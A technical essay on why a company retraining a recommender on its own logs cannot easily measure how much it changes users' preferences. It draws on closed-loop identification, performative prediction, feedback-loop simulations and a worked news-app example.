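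Control engineers studied these problems in the 1970s because they often have to model an industrial process while a controller is running it, as switching the controller off may be unsafe or disrupt production. In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) analyze a process with the same equation as the news reader's. They find that when the controller responds in proportion to the state, infinitely many pairs of values fit the data equally well, even if the controller's exact setting is known.

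Switching between controllers helps. Gustavsson and colleagues calculate that without an outside signal, a process with *m* inputs and *n* outputs requires at least 1 + *m*/*n* controllers. When *m* and *n* are equal, two controllers are enough, provided that the matrix of differences between the controllers has an inverse.

For a news app with ten topics, the two policies must therefore differ in a way that involves all ten. If an update changes only how the app recommends sport, comparing the logs can reveal the influence of sport stories but not of crime stories.

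### From straight lines to the general case

The problem doesn't depend on the straight-line model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a lender that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's setup, a system observes a person's features *X* and issues a prediction *f*(*X*), and the outcome *Y* depends on both. The question is what the outcome would have been for the same person under a different prediction. For the news app, *X* is the reader's current interest, the app's recommendation takes the place of *f*(*X*), and *Y* is the reader's interest next week.

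Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if *f* is deterministic, so that the same features always lead to the same prediction, this question can't be answered from the data without further assumptions. This is because one can always build a model that leaves out the prediction and reconstructs its effect from the features. Such a model matches every outcome in the data as well as the true one does, but it implies that a different prediction would have led to the same outcome. For the news reader, this model is the fit (0.9, 0).

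They also calculate what happens when an analyst leaves the prediction out and learns *Y* from *X* alone. Suppose *Y* = *g*(*X*) + *α*·*f*(*X*) + noise, and the company replaces *f* with a new rule *f*′. For squared error, their result implies that the model's average loss rises by exactly

*α*² · E[(*f*(*X*) − *f*′(*X*))²].

For a broader class of loss functions, they prove upper and lower bounds proportional to the same quantity, so the loss grows with the strength of the effect and the distance between the old and new rules. One-step squared error rises by 0.01 times the average of *u*² when the news app moves from *x* = *u* to *x* = 0.5*u*, but by only 0.0004 times that average when it moves to *x* = 0.9*u*. A small error after an update may therefore mean only that the new policy resembles the old one.

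Recording what the system did is necessary, but it isn't always enough. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated outcomes using census income data, with 200,000 training examples. When a deterministic linear model had produced the predictions, a second model trained on both the features and the predictions attributed the entire outcome to the predictions. It then did worse under a new predictor than a model trained without the predictions. When the researchers added random noise to the original predictions, the same method did as well under the new predictor as a model trained on that predictor's own data.

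The noise created overlap, which means that the logs contain every action whose effect must be predicted in each kind of situation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of a new rule's predictions is identifiable if, for every set of features, the old rule could have produced any prediction the new rule might make.

An anti-manipulation objective needs more than this, because it requires predictions of what would happen under the baseline as well as under the new policy. If the app varies its recommendations only slightly at random, the logs will show the effect of small changes, but not how a keen reader's interest would develop with no extra crime news. In the linear example, any variation is enough to extrapolate from small changes to large ones, but a company can't assume that real readers respond linearly.

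Overlap is also harder to achieve when a person's history matters, because the logs must then, in principle, contain every relevant action after every kind of history. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) demonstrate this in *Causal Inference out of Control* using records of US avocado sales, where price is the action and demand is the outcome. They classed prices and demand as high or low, then grouped the records by recent demand. Every group contained both high and low prices when they used only the latest period, but when they used the last nine, 26% of the data fell in groups with no high prices and 20% in groups with no low prices. A recommender has far more than two possible actions, and its users' histories are much longer.

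### Separating the effects without randomization

Random variation has drawbacks, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe two ways to identify influence without it, using a deterministic rule. Both assume that the effects of the features and the prediction add up. For the news app, this means that a given recommendation raises next week's interest by the same amount whether or not the reader already likes crime stories.

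One method works if the policy is more complicated than the way preferences develop by themselves. Suppose the app gives keen readers disproportionately more crime news, following *x* = *u* + 0.1*u*². Next week's average interest is then

0.7*u* + 0.2(*u* + 0.1*u*²) = 0.9*u* + 0.02*u*².

If the company knows that interest would follow a straight line without the policy, the curve must come from the policy, and *b* = 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where the outcome changes in proportion to the prediction and the prediction rule is "overparameterized", meaning too complex for the class of functions that describes the features' direct effect. They expect the complexity condition to hold often, because modern machine learning models tend to be more complex than the relationships they describe.

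But the logs would look the same if the policy had no influence and interest naturally developed as 0.9*u* + 0.02*u*². The company would still conclude that *b* = 0.2. The method also fails if the preference-dynamics model is flexible enough to fit the policy's curve as natural change. A large neural network, such as the transformer in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, may well be that flexible.

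The other method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, uses sudden changes in what the policy does. An app that picks one lead story has to switch topics at some threshold, such as from politics to crime when a reader's interest passes 0.5. Readers at 0.49 and 0.51 are almost alike, but only those at 0.51 get the crime lead. If next week's interest jumps at that threshold, the size of the jump measures the effect of the lead.

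Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that discrete predictions identify the prediction's effect for everyone if the features vary continuously, the prediction's effect and the features' direct effect are additive, and the direct effect is smooth. If the effects aren't additive, the comparison is reliable only near the switching point, and we can learn little from it about readers far above 0.5, whom the app may have influenced most. They therefore advise changing a predictor gradually and distrusting conclusions about rules very different from the current one, and a baseline without recommendations may be such a rule.

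A policy that depends on its own past actions offers another way. Cheng and colleagues study platforms that respond both to a user's latest behavior and to what the platform did before. Suppose the news app smooths its recommendations, using

*x*(*t*) = 0.8·*u*(*t*) + 0.2·*x*(*t*−1).

Two readers both have an interest of 1 this week. Last week the app gave one of them *x* = 1 and the other *x* = 0, so this week it gives them *x* = 1 and *x* = 0.8. Next week their interest will be, on average, 0.90 and 0.86. Dividing the 0.04 difference in interest by the 0.2 difference in this week's recommendations gives *b* = 0.2.

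The variation here comes from outside events, such as breaking news, that moved readers' interests in different ways, not from randomization by the app. Cheng and colleagues prove that independent shocks in two consecutive periods are enough to identify the effect if the policy is sufficiently responsive, even if an auditor sees only one step of the interaction. With only one step visible, a single shock is not enough. Under the policy *x*(*t*) = *u*(*t*), no number of shocks can identify the effect, because readers with the same interest always get the same recommendations.

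This method assumes that last week's recommendation affects next week's interest only through this week's interest. If last week's story was the first part of a series and readers return for the next part, the comparison will mix the two effects. The method also assumes that the shocks are independent over time, which a court case that keeps crime in the news for months would violate.

Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009) prove in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* that, for linear systems, a sufficiently complex controller can make the data informative even without an outside signal. How complex it must be depends on the model the engineer wants to fit. For example, if the news app responded to the reader's interest in both of the last two weeks, the company could recover *b*, provided that interest two weeks ago had no direct effect of its own.

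All these methods therefore assume that preferences develop more simply than the policy acts. Gustavsson and colleagues show that an engineer can't always confirm such an assumption from the same data. For a linear system under fixed, noise-free feedback, they construct other systems that have more complicated dynamics but produce exactly the same relation between inputs and outputs. A company would need evidence from outside that data about how people's preferences develop.

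### When ignorance is harmless

A policy can often control a system well without separating persistence from influence. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) analyzes this for linear systems with quadratic costs. One of its examples has the same equation as the news reader's. The controller's goal is to keep the state close to zero, with no penalty on effort. The best policy is *x* = −(*a*/*b*)·*u*, which exactly cancels whatever remains of this week's interest.

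With the true values of 0.7 and 0.2, this policy is *x* = −3.5*u*. The pairs (0.35, 0.1) and (1.4, 0.4) fit its logs as well as the true values do. In each pair the first value is 3.5 times the second, so all three models lead to the same policy, and identifying the correct one would not improve the controller's performance.

Vignola and colleagues call an error in the model "invisible" if data from the best controller can't reveal it, and "harmless" if small errors of that kind don't noticeably worsen the controller's performance. When every invisible error is harmless, a controller can explore briefly and then act on its latest estimates. They prove that its expected regret, meaning the total performance it loses over *T* steps compared with a controller that knows the system, grows no faster than (log *T*)².

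Even in ordinary control, this depends on what the controller's objective penalizes. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, gives an example where it penalizes effort. Raising persistence from 0.6 to 0.63 and influence from 1 to 1.1 leaves the data under the original controller unchanged, but the best response to the state rises from 0.30 to about 0.31. Liu proves that when the data can hide a change in the best response, the worst-case extra loss among systems close to a known one grows like the square root of *T*, and otherwise no faster than log *T*.

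These results don't extend to an anti-manipulation objective that penalizes influence. The objectives in both papers depend only on the states that occur and the controller's effort, so two models that make the same predictions about what happens under a policy also give it the same score. A penalty on influence also depends on what would have happened without the policy, and the two models' predictions about that can differ.

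Under *x* = −3.5*u*, the three models with a ratio of 3.5 all predict that a reader whose interest starts at 1 will have an average interest of 0 the next week. Without the policy, that reader's interest would be 0.7, 0.35 or 1.4, depending on the model. The estimated influence varies by a factor of four, although the models predict the same data and give the same best policy for keeping interest near zero.

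The same is true of the original news policy, *x* = *u*. Its influence after *n* weeks is

(*a* + *b*)*ⁿ* − *aⁿ*.

The logs determine the first term but not the second. An error in dividing the 0.9 between persistence and influence therefore cannot be detected from the logs, yet it directly changes the penalty. The same error would be harmless if the objective depended only on the reader's actual interest.

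A strict penalty could make the missing number harder to learn. Vignola and colleagues study a family of systems in which, as an unknown parameter approaches zero, the best controller acts less and its data provide less information about that parameter. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) gives an extreme example, in which a controller that wrongly believes an action has no effect never tries it. Likewise, the news app that never leads with crime gets no data on the effect of doing so.

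Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective doesn't require the missing number if it holds preferences fixed, but it does if it lets them develop under a default policy. Even if the objective holds preferences fixed, the company won't know how much the app is changing its readers' preferences.

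## What has recommender research found about training on algorithm-shaped data?

Retraining can mislead a company even if its recommender never changes what anybody wants. Suppose a reader with fixed tastes opens 40% of the sport stories and 30% of the crime stories they are shown. The news app gives 80 of every 100 lead slots to whichever topic has drawn more clicks so far, and 20 to the other. If crime happens to get ahead at the start, the next 100 slots bring 24 clicks on crime and 8 on sport. A model that counts clicks will estimate that the reader prefers crime by three to one. The app will keep favouring crime, and every later refit will produce the same ratio.

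This is algorithmic confounding, in which logged behavior mixes what people prefer with what the algorithm led them to do. Dividing clicks by stories shown is a simple correction in this example, giving 24/80 = 30% for crime and 8/20 = 40% for sport. It works only because the app recorded what it showed and kept showing some sport.

Most research on this problem simulates users whose preferences stay fixed, so any distortion in the logs must come from the recommender. This separates the damage a feedback loop does to the data from the further damage it can do by changing people's preferences.

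### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, built a simulation that several later studies reuse. User *u* gets a utility from item *i* of

*V*(*u*, *i*) = *P*(*u*, *i*) + *Q*(*u*, *i*),

where *P* is the part the user can foresee and *Q* is the part the user cannot. On average, *P* makes up 98% of the total. The recommender observes neither. Utility depends on how well the user's fixed preferences match the item's attributes, each described by 20 numbers.

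At every step, each user consumes one item, and never the same item twice. The user picks the item with the highest value of

rank^(−0.8) × *P*(*u*, *i*).

A user will therefore choose the item in tenth place over the one in first place only if they expect to value it more than six times as much.

Chaney and colleagues tested six kinds of recommender on 100 simulated users. One ranked items by popularity, one by their attributes (content filtering), and one by what the user's social contacts had chosen (social filtering). A fourth used matrix factorization, which infers hidden tastes from patterns in who chose what. For comparison, they also included a random recommender and an "ideal" one that ranked items by their true utility. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

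In the single-training runs, users saw only new items for 50 steps, then the recommender trained once and ran for another 50 steps without retraining. In the repeated-training runs, the recommender started after 10 steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90, using all the data so far. The paper mentions 1,000 time intervals in one place, but both schedules add up to 100 steps. Ten new items arrived at each step, so 1,000 is probably the number of items.

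To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the recommender rated most similar. They calculated each pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had consumed divided by the number that at least one had consumed. They then subtracted the same pair's index under the ideal recommender, because people with similar tastes should have some items in common.

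When recommenders were trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed overlap above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users further below their ideal utility tended to have more excess overlap. Homogenization and concentration did not always go together. Matrix factorization and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix factorization spread consumption more unevenly across items.

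Chaney and colleagues plot these effects without stating their sizes, so the study is better evidence of their direction than of their magnitude. The two schedules also differ in more than retraining. The single-training recommender learned from 50 steps of data it had not influenced, while the repeatedly retrained one had only 10 such steps.

### A result that depended on one line of code

Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021) present *T-RECS*, a software package for simulations of this kind. To test it, they rebuilt Chaney and colleagues' experiment from its published description and ran 400 trials of each recommender. They also found mild homogenization when recommenders were trained once and much more when they were trained repeatedly. They had to guess at several details, such as whether a new item could reappear in a user's list.

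*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same team at first guessed wrong about how to pair users. They used users' true preferences instead of the recommender's estimates, a difference of one line of code in hundreds. With that line, matrix factorization and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did, the opposite of the original finding.

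One likely reason is that a recommender estimates preferences from what people consumed. Two users who consumed the same items get similar estimates, so pairing users by those estimates selects pairs with a lot of overlap. The pairs are not selected for overlap under the ideal recommender, so the comparison is biased toward finding excess overlap. With repeated training, users are also paired again at every step, which may exaggerate the contrast with single training.

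Part of the original finding doesn't depend on these pairs, because Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random. Again, every recommender except the random one raised overlap above the ideal level. The popularity recommender raised it most and content filtering least. Winecoff and colleagues add that in a separate simulation by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations made users more alike on a similar measure.

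The results for random pairs and for truly similar pairs could both arise if a recommender blurs the differences between people, which would give two random users too much in common and two users with the same unusual taste too little. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results better than the claim that retraining makes everyone the same.

### Weighting the log by what the system could have shown

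*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes a way to correct distorted logs without requiring purely random recommendations. In its causal model, ratings determine the system's estimate of each user's preferences, and that estimate determines what the system recommends next. A user's true preferences affect future recommendations only through the estimate.

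The company knows the estimate and how the system acts on it, so it can calculate each recommendation's propensity, which is the probability that the system chose it. Dividing each logged response by its propensity removes the advantage of items that the system showed often.

For example, suppose the news app classifies 1,000 readers as crime fans and 1,000 as non-fans. It leads with a crime story for 90% of fans and 10% of non-fans, chosen at random within each group. Fans open 60% of crime leads and non-fans open 20%, so the average would be 40% if every reader were shown one. But the log contains 900 responses from fans and only 100 from non-fans, which gives a raw average of 56%. Weighting each fan's response by 1/0.9 and each non-fan's by 1/0.1 gives both groups a total weight of 1,000 and brings the average back to 40%.

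This breaks down when a recommendation had no chance of happening, because the weight would be infinite. Many recommenders, for instance, never show a person the same item twice. Krauth and colleagues fill such gaps with responses from times when the system could have recommended the item. They prove that the resulting estimate of the training objective is unbiased under three conditions:

- Recommending an item to a user doesn't affect that user's ratings of other items, or other users' ratings, at the same step.
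- A user's response to a recommended item follows the same distribution whenever the recommendation comes.
- For every user and item, there is some step at which the system might have recommended that item to that user.

The last condition means that the method still needs some randomness. If the app always leads with the top-scoring story, the log has no examples of other choices to reweight. An initial random round would formally satisfy the condition, but the company would have only that round's data for stories the app never led with again.

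Krauth and colleagues compare their method with earlier ones on a benchmark with a lot of randomness. It has 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, and a fixed formula stands in for the retrained recommender. The first recommendation is random. After that, each of a user's top 100 items is ten times as likely to be recommended as each of the others, so nearly half of all recommendations come from outside the top 100. On randomly chosen test ratings, the mean squared error was 2.001 without correction, 1.896 with the best earlier correction and 1.818 with the new one, which is 9% lower than without correction. If a system rarely departed from its top choices, the weights would be larger and noisier, and correction might help less.

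Two further simulations compared the usual retrained recommender with a copy that used the same algorithm but learned from randomly drawn items, so any difference between them comes from the data. One simulation used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, and the other recreated Chaney and colleagues' environment. The correction improved predictions in both, but the copy trained on randomly drawn items usually did better still.

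The results on homogenization were mixed. With the film ratings, the loop made users' recommendations more alike, and the correction reduced the effect. In Chaney and colleagues' environment, both the copy that learned from random data and the correction made recommendations more alike than the retrained recommender did. The loop therefore can't have caused the homogenization there, at least when measured by the items recommended to users rather than the items they consumed. Comparing the algorithm with an ideal recommender, as the original study did, would not have revealed this, because that method counts every shortcoming of the algorithm as an effect of the loop.

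### Separating retraining from everything else

Two simulations from 2026 start from records of real behavior, but only one of them isolates retraining.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retraining each one monthly. They tested five adoption rates from zero to 100%, where the adoption rate is the probability that a user takes an item from the recommender's list instead of choosing independently.

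The paradox in the title is that recommenders seem to make each person's consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied. The results after the two years partly fitted this. On Last.fm, users who followed more recommendations spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon that difference was small, but customers' combined purchases became concentrated on fewer items. Under one recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, where zero means all items sell equally. Raising its adoption from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between Amazon customers, whereas on Last.fm no recommender raised it by more than about 15%.

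Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each setting over time and found that individual variety fell month after month at every adoption rate. They attribute this to the feedback loop, but variety fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where users never take a recommendation and so can't be narrowed by one. A more likely cause is how the simulated users choose for themselves. Of the items they consider, 40% are ones they have often chosen before and another 40% are popular with everyone, and the simulation updates both lists from its own log. Their preferences are therefore only loosely fixed. The decline over time doesn't show an effect of retraining, although the differences between adoption rates do show an effect of the recommenders.

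Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, tested the effect of retraining by simulating 4,000 residents each in Boston, San Francisco and Detroit and 8,000 in Chicago. The residents followed real daily schedules from phone location data, repeated for about three years, while a recommender suggested where they should eat. Each week, the recommender retrained on the previous four months of visits. In the control runs, the same recommender was trained only once, on real visits, and everything else was identical.

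Weng and colleagues measured two outcomes. One was the share of food venues that no simulated resident had visited in the previous three months. If *U*₁ is this share with retraining and *U*₀ the share without, the part of the loss due to retraining is

(*U*₁ − *U*₀) / *U*₁.

The other was income segregation, which is zero when a person's time at venues is split evenly among people from four income groups and one when the person meets only a single group. These are the results for Boston, averaged over the last six months of five simulations:

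| How the recommender ranks venues | Unvisited, trained once | Unvisited, retrained weekly | Part of the loss due to retraining | Change in segregation due to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the person's own past visits | 15.1% | 45.8% | 67% | +0.046 |
| By similarity to venues the person has visited | 5.1% | 21.0% | 75% | 0.000 |
| By the visits of similar people | 19.3% | 61.8% | 69% | −0.025 |
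| By where everyone tends to go next | 12.0% | 47.1% | 75% | −0.027 |

Across all four cities, retraining accounted for 55–75% of the loss of venues with every recommender. It also amplified whatever tendency a recommender had to raise or lower segregation. In Boston, segregation in residents' real visits was 0.291. The recommender based on a person's own visits exceeded that level when trained once, and retraining pushed it higher. Segregation was below 0.291 with the two recommenders that relied most on other people's visits, and it fell further with retraining.

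Venues disappear because the recommender learns only from recent visits. A venue that gets no visitors for four months drops out of the training data, and the recommender stops suggesting it. The news app has the same problem when it stops leading with crime, except that the venue recommender loses information it once had. A company that kept its old logs would presumably lose fewer venues, though Weng and colleagues didn't test this.

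The main runs also give the recommender more power than a real one has. Residents always follow its suggestions, choosing among up to 20 venues with probabilities proportional to its scores. After the first four months, the recommender is therefore learning from its own output, and the new data contain no fresh evidence of anyone's tastes. When Boston residents sometimes ignored the suggestions, fewer venues went unvisited. The 55–75% figure is thus a clean measurement of what retraining does when the recommender has nearly complete influence, but it is not an estimate for real cities.

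Standard accuracy tests would have missed all of this because they score a recommender on real visits that it didn't influence. In every city, the recommender with the best score produced the most segregation. Weng and colleagues also found that moving less popular venues up the list in Boston could cut the number of unvisited venues by 54–75% while losing no more than 15% of measured accuracy. Standard tests would make this remedy look worse, since they measure the lost accuracy but not the reduction in unvisited venues.

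### How much of the evidence comes from real users

Most tests of remedies for these loops also rely on simulation, or don't retrain the model at all. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 records for studies that had tested a remedy over repeated updates, either in a simulation or on live users. Only 24 qualified, and two of those were not about recommenders. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulations, seven only live experiments, and three both. Stoecker and colleagues also cite a survey of popularity-bias research in which 115 of 127 studies used fixed datasets without updating the model.

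Live experiments don't fully make up for the weaknesses of simulations. Thirteen of the 24 studies, especially the live ones, measured only performance, such as click-through rates. A remedy can raise clicks without bringing the model closer to what people want. Simulations can test for this because the researcher specifies the true preferences, but the result depends on assumptions about how people choose.

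### What carries over to models of preference change

Missing data cause problems even when preferences stay the same. A preference-dynamics model refit only on recent logs can lose information about stories the policy no longer shows, just as the city recommenders lost venues. Keeping old logs guards against this, as long as people still respond as they did when the company collected those logs.

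Chaney and colleagues point out that tests on logged data favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the log. So even if the news app's model accurately predicts held-out clicks from the current policy, its baseline may still be wrong. An audit could also repeat the pairing problem if it looks for manipulation by comparing readers whom the model rates as similar, because each refit changes which readers are compared.

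The never-retrained control would be useful in an experiment like Carroll and colleagues' test of a penalty on preference shifts. A researcher could run two copies of the system, refit the preference-dynamics model in one and freeze it in the other, then compare both models' estimates of the policy's influence with its true influence in the simulation. None of the studies above makes this comparison. With real readers, the results would be harder to interpret because a frozen model also goes out of date for reasons unrelated to the policy.

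In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, people's behavior converged while their tastes stayed the same, so the findings on homogenization are not evidence that recommenders change preferences. A preference-dynamics model fitted to such a log could produce a false estimate of taste change and penalize a policy for influence on tastes that it never had. Carroll and colleagues' model is partly protected from this error because it accounts for which items each list offered, provided that the log records every list and the assumed choice model is right.

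Krauth and colleagues' correction is the hardest result to transfer to models of preference change, because it assumes that a person responds to an item in the same way at any time. Suppose a reader opens 30% of crime leads in January and 60% in June, after months of seeing them. The correction would treat these as two noisy measurements of one fixed taste and might settle on something near 45%, which describes the reader in neither month. They suggest letting preferences vary with time but don't test this. The date alone isn't enough either, because two readers in June may differ if the app showed crime to only one of them.

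Using an anti-manipulation objective therefore requires knowing how people respond to whole sequences of recommendations, but weighting by propensity becomes impractical for long sequences. If the app flipped a fair coin each day to decide whether to lead with crime, any particular 30-day sequence would have a propensity of about one in a billion.

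## Where does repeated retraining settle?

If a company keeps retraining a model on data that the model helped produce, the model may eventually change very little with each refit. The company could easily take this stability as a sign that the model is good. The theory of performative prediction explains when retraining settles like this and how good the resulting model is, though most of its results are about ordinary predictive models rather than models of preference change.

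### Models that change their own data

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, some forecast will still come true after it is published.

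*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning. It represents a model by its parameters *θ*, the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying the model produces data with distribution *D*(*θ*), and the distribution map is the rule that links each model to its distribution. The company doesn't know this map and sees only data from the models it has deployed.

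Suppose a news app uses a single number, *θ*, to predict how strongly readers prefer crime stories, on a scale where the average would be 1 without the app's influence. The app promotes crime in proportion to *θ*, which raises the mean preference to 1 + 0.5*θ*. If *z* is a reader's preference, the app trains *θ* to minimize the average of

*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) = ½(*θ* − *z*)² + ¼*θ*².

The first term penalizes prediction errors, and the second, a regularizer, penalizes large parameters. When the mean preference is *m*, the best *θ* is *m*/1.5.

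Perdomo and colleagues call retraining "repeated risk minimization". Each new model minimizes the average loss on data from the previous one:

*θₜ*₊₁ = argmin over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θₜ*).

In the example, this gives *θₜ*₊₁ = (1 + 0.5*θₜ*)/1.5. The losses below leave out the spread among readers, which *θ* doesn't affect.

| Refit | *θ* | Mean preference once deployed | Average loss once deployed |
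|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 1.444 | 0.352 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 1.481 | 0.366 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.5 | 0.375 |

The model *θ* = 1 is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns it unchanged. The last column is the performative risk, the average loss on the data a model itself produces:

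PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. Here the optimum is *θ* = 0.667, which the first refit happened to reach. Further retraining moved the model away from this value, and the loss rose by an eighth.

Refitting can't reveal this mistake because it compares all models on the same data. On the stable model's data, where the mean preference is 1.5, the stable model's loss is 0.375 and the optimal model's is 0.458. The company would have to deploy the optimal model to discover that it does better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can confirm that a model is stable using that model's data alone, but to confirm that it is optimal, the company must know what data every other model would produce.

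### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if three constants are in the right proportion.

- **Sensitivity, *ε*,** limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are a distance *d* apart, their data distributions are at most *εd* apart. The distance between distributions is the average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other, by the shortest route. In the example, raising *θ* by 1 shifts every reader by 0.5, so *ε* = 0.5.
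- **Smoothness, *β*,** limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves. The slope with respect to *θ* is 1.5*θ* − *z*, so moving *z* by 1 changes it by 1, and *β* = 1.
- **Strong convexity, *γ*,** is the least curvature the loss has as *θ* varies. If the loss is a steep-sided bowl, a small change in the data moves the bottom of the bowl only slightly. In the example, *γ* = 1.5.

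If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, retraining converges from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. Perdomo and colleagues define *β* to cover changes in *θ* as well as in *z*, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a shorter proof in which *β* only has to cover changes in *z*.

The proof starts with two models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most *εd*, so at any *θ*, the slopes of the average loss on the two sets of data differ by at most *βεd*. At the best fit to one set, the slope on that set is zero, so the slope on the other is at most *βεd*. Since the curvature is at least *γ*, the best fit to the other set is at most *βεd*/*γ* away.

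If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, refitting therefore brings any two models closer together, and with repeated refitting they all converge to the same model. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 × 1/1.5 = 1/3, and the distance from *θ* = 1 shrinks by this factor each time, from 1 to 0.333, 0.111 and 0.037.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. A model refitted each time to the latest outcome alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

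Strong influence can also prevent convergence. If the mean preference were 1 + 2*θ*, each refit would multiply the distance to the fixed point by 2/1.5, and *θ* would grow without limit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that enough regularization restores convergence when the outcome combines a fixed signal with a multiple of the model's own prediction, as it does here. Replacing the penalty ¼*θ*² with 2*θ*² would make retraining settle at *θ* = 0.333. The mean preference would still rise to 1.667, so regularization can stabilize the model without removing its influence.

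### A stable model can have a large influence

In the original example, the stable model has raised the mean preference from 1 to 1.5, but a refit still returns *θ* = 1. A company that looks for changes between refits will therefore find nothing to fix. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never give a reason to change them.

Accurate predictions don't rule out influence either. Without the regularizer, retraining would settle at *θ* = 2 with a mean preference of 2. The model would then be exactly right on average, and performatively optimal as well as stable, even though it had doubled readers' preference for crime. Perdomo (2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*) proves that there is always an efficient way to predict social events accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but also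 shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

Measuring the company's influence requires comparing people's data with what they would have been if the company had acted differently. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review one such measure, performative power, which is the largest average distance the company could move people's data by switching to another action in a given set. If the only alternative to the stable model is *θ* = 0, the app's performative power is 0.5. An anti-manipulation penalty requires the same kind of comparison, which a model's stability doesn't provide.

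The company could learn more from the models it trained before the stable one. In Hardt's setting, two successive updates are enough to identify the strength of the feedback. The app's first update was 0.667 and its second was 0.222, a ratio of 1/3. Multiplying this ratio by 1.5 to undo the regularizer gives 0.5, the true effect of *θ* on the mean preference. The same calculation recovers the value of 1 for the mean preference without influence.

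Once retraining has settled, both updates are zero and the ratio is undefined, so a company that wants to use this method should keep its early models and their logs. Outside changes also distort the ratio. If a much-discussed trial had raised the uninfluenced mean from 1 to 1.1 just before the second refit, the second update would have been 0.289 and the estimated feedback 0.65.

### Why the optimal model is no safer

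A company might try to do better than repeated retraining by looking for the performatively optimal model. This search accounts for the model's effect on the data, but only to reduce the loss.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the performative risk of a new model into two parts. The first is its loss on the current data, which the company can reduce by learning. The second is the change in its loss when deployment changes the data, which the company can exploit by steering people. Suppose the news app replaces its stable model with the optimal one. The loss on the current data rises from 0.375 to 0.458, but deployment then changes readers, which lowers the loss by 0.125, to 0.333.

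In this case, steering lowers the mean preference from 1.5 to 1.333, but only because the regularizer favors small values of *θ*. With another loss, the optimal model can influence people more than the stable one does.

We can adapt a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues to the news app. Half the readers are crime fans. Without any influence, fans open 60% of crime leads and the other readers open 40%. The model predicts that a fan will open a crime lead with probability ½ + *θ* and that any other reader will with probability ½ − *θ*. Those predictions shift the true probabilities to 0.6 + *θ*/4 for fans and 0.4 − *θ*/4 for the others.

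| | *θ* | Predicted for fans | True for fans | Mean squared error on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| Optimal model | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.230 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, and its probabilities are off by five percentage points. It still has the lower error on individual clicks, because the exaggeration widens the actual difference between the groups and makes each reader's choices less random. Minimizing performative risk can therefore reward a company for making people easier to predict.

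When influence is weak, the choice between the stable and optimal models matters less. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, the two are at most 2*Lε*/*γ* apart, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasize in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart when influence is strong. In the worst cases, a stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

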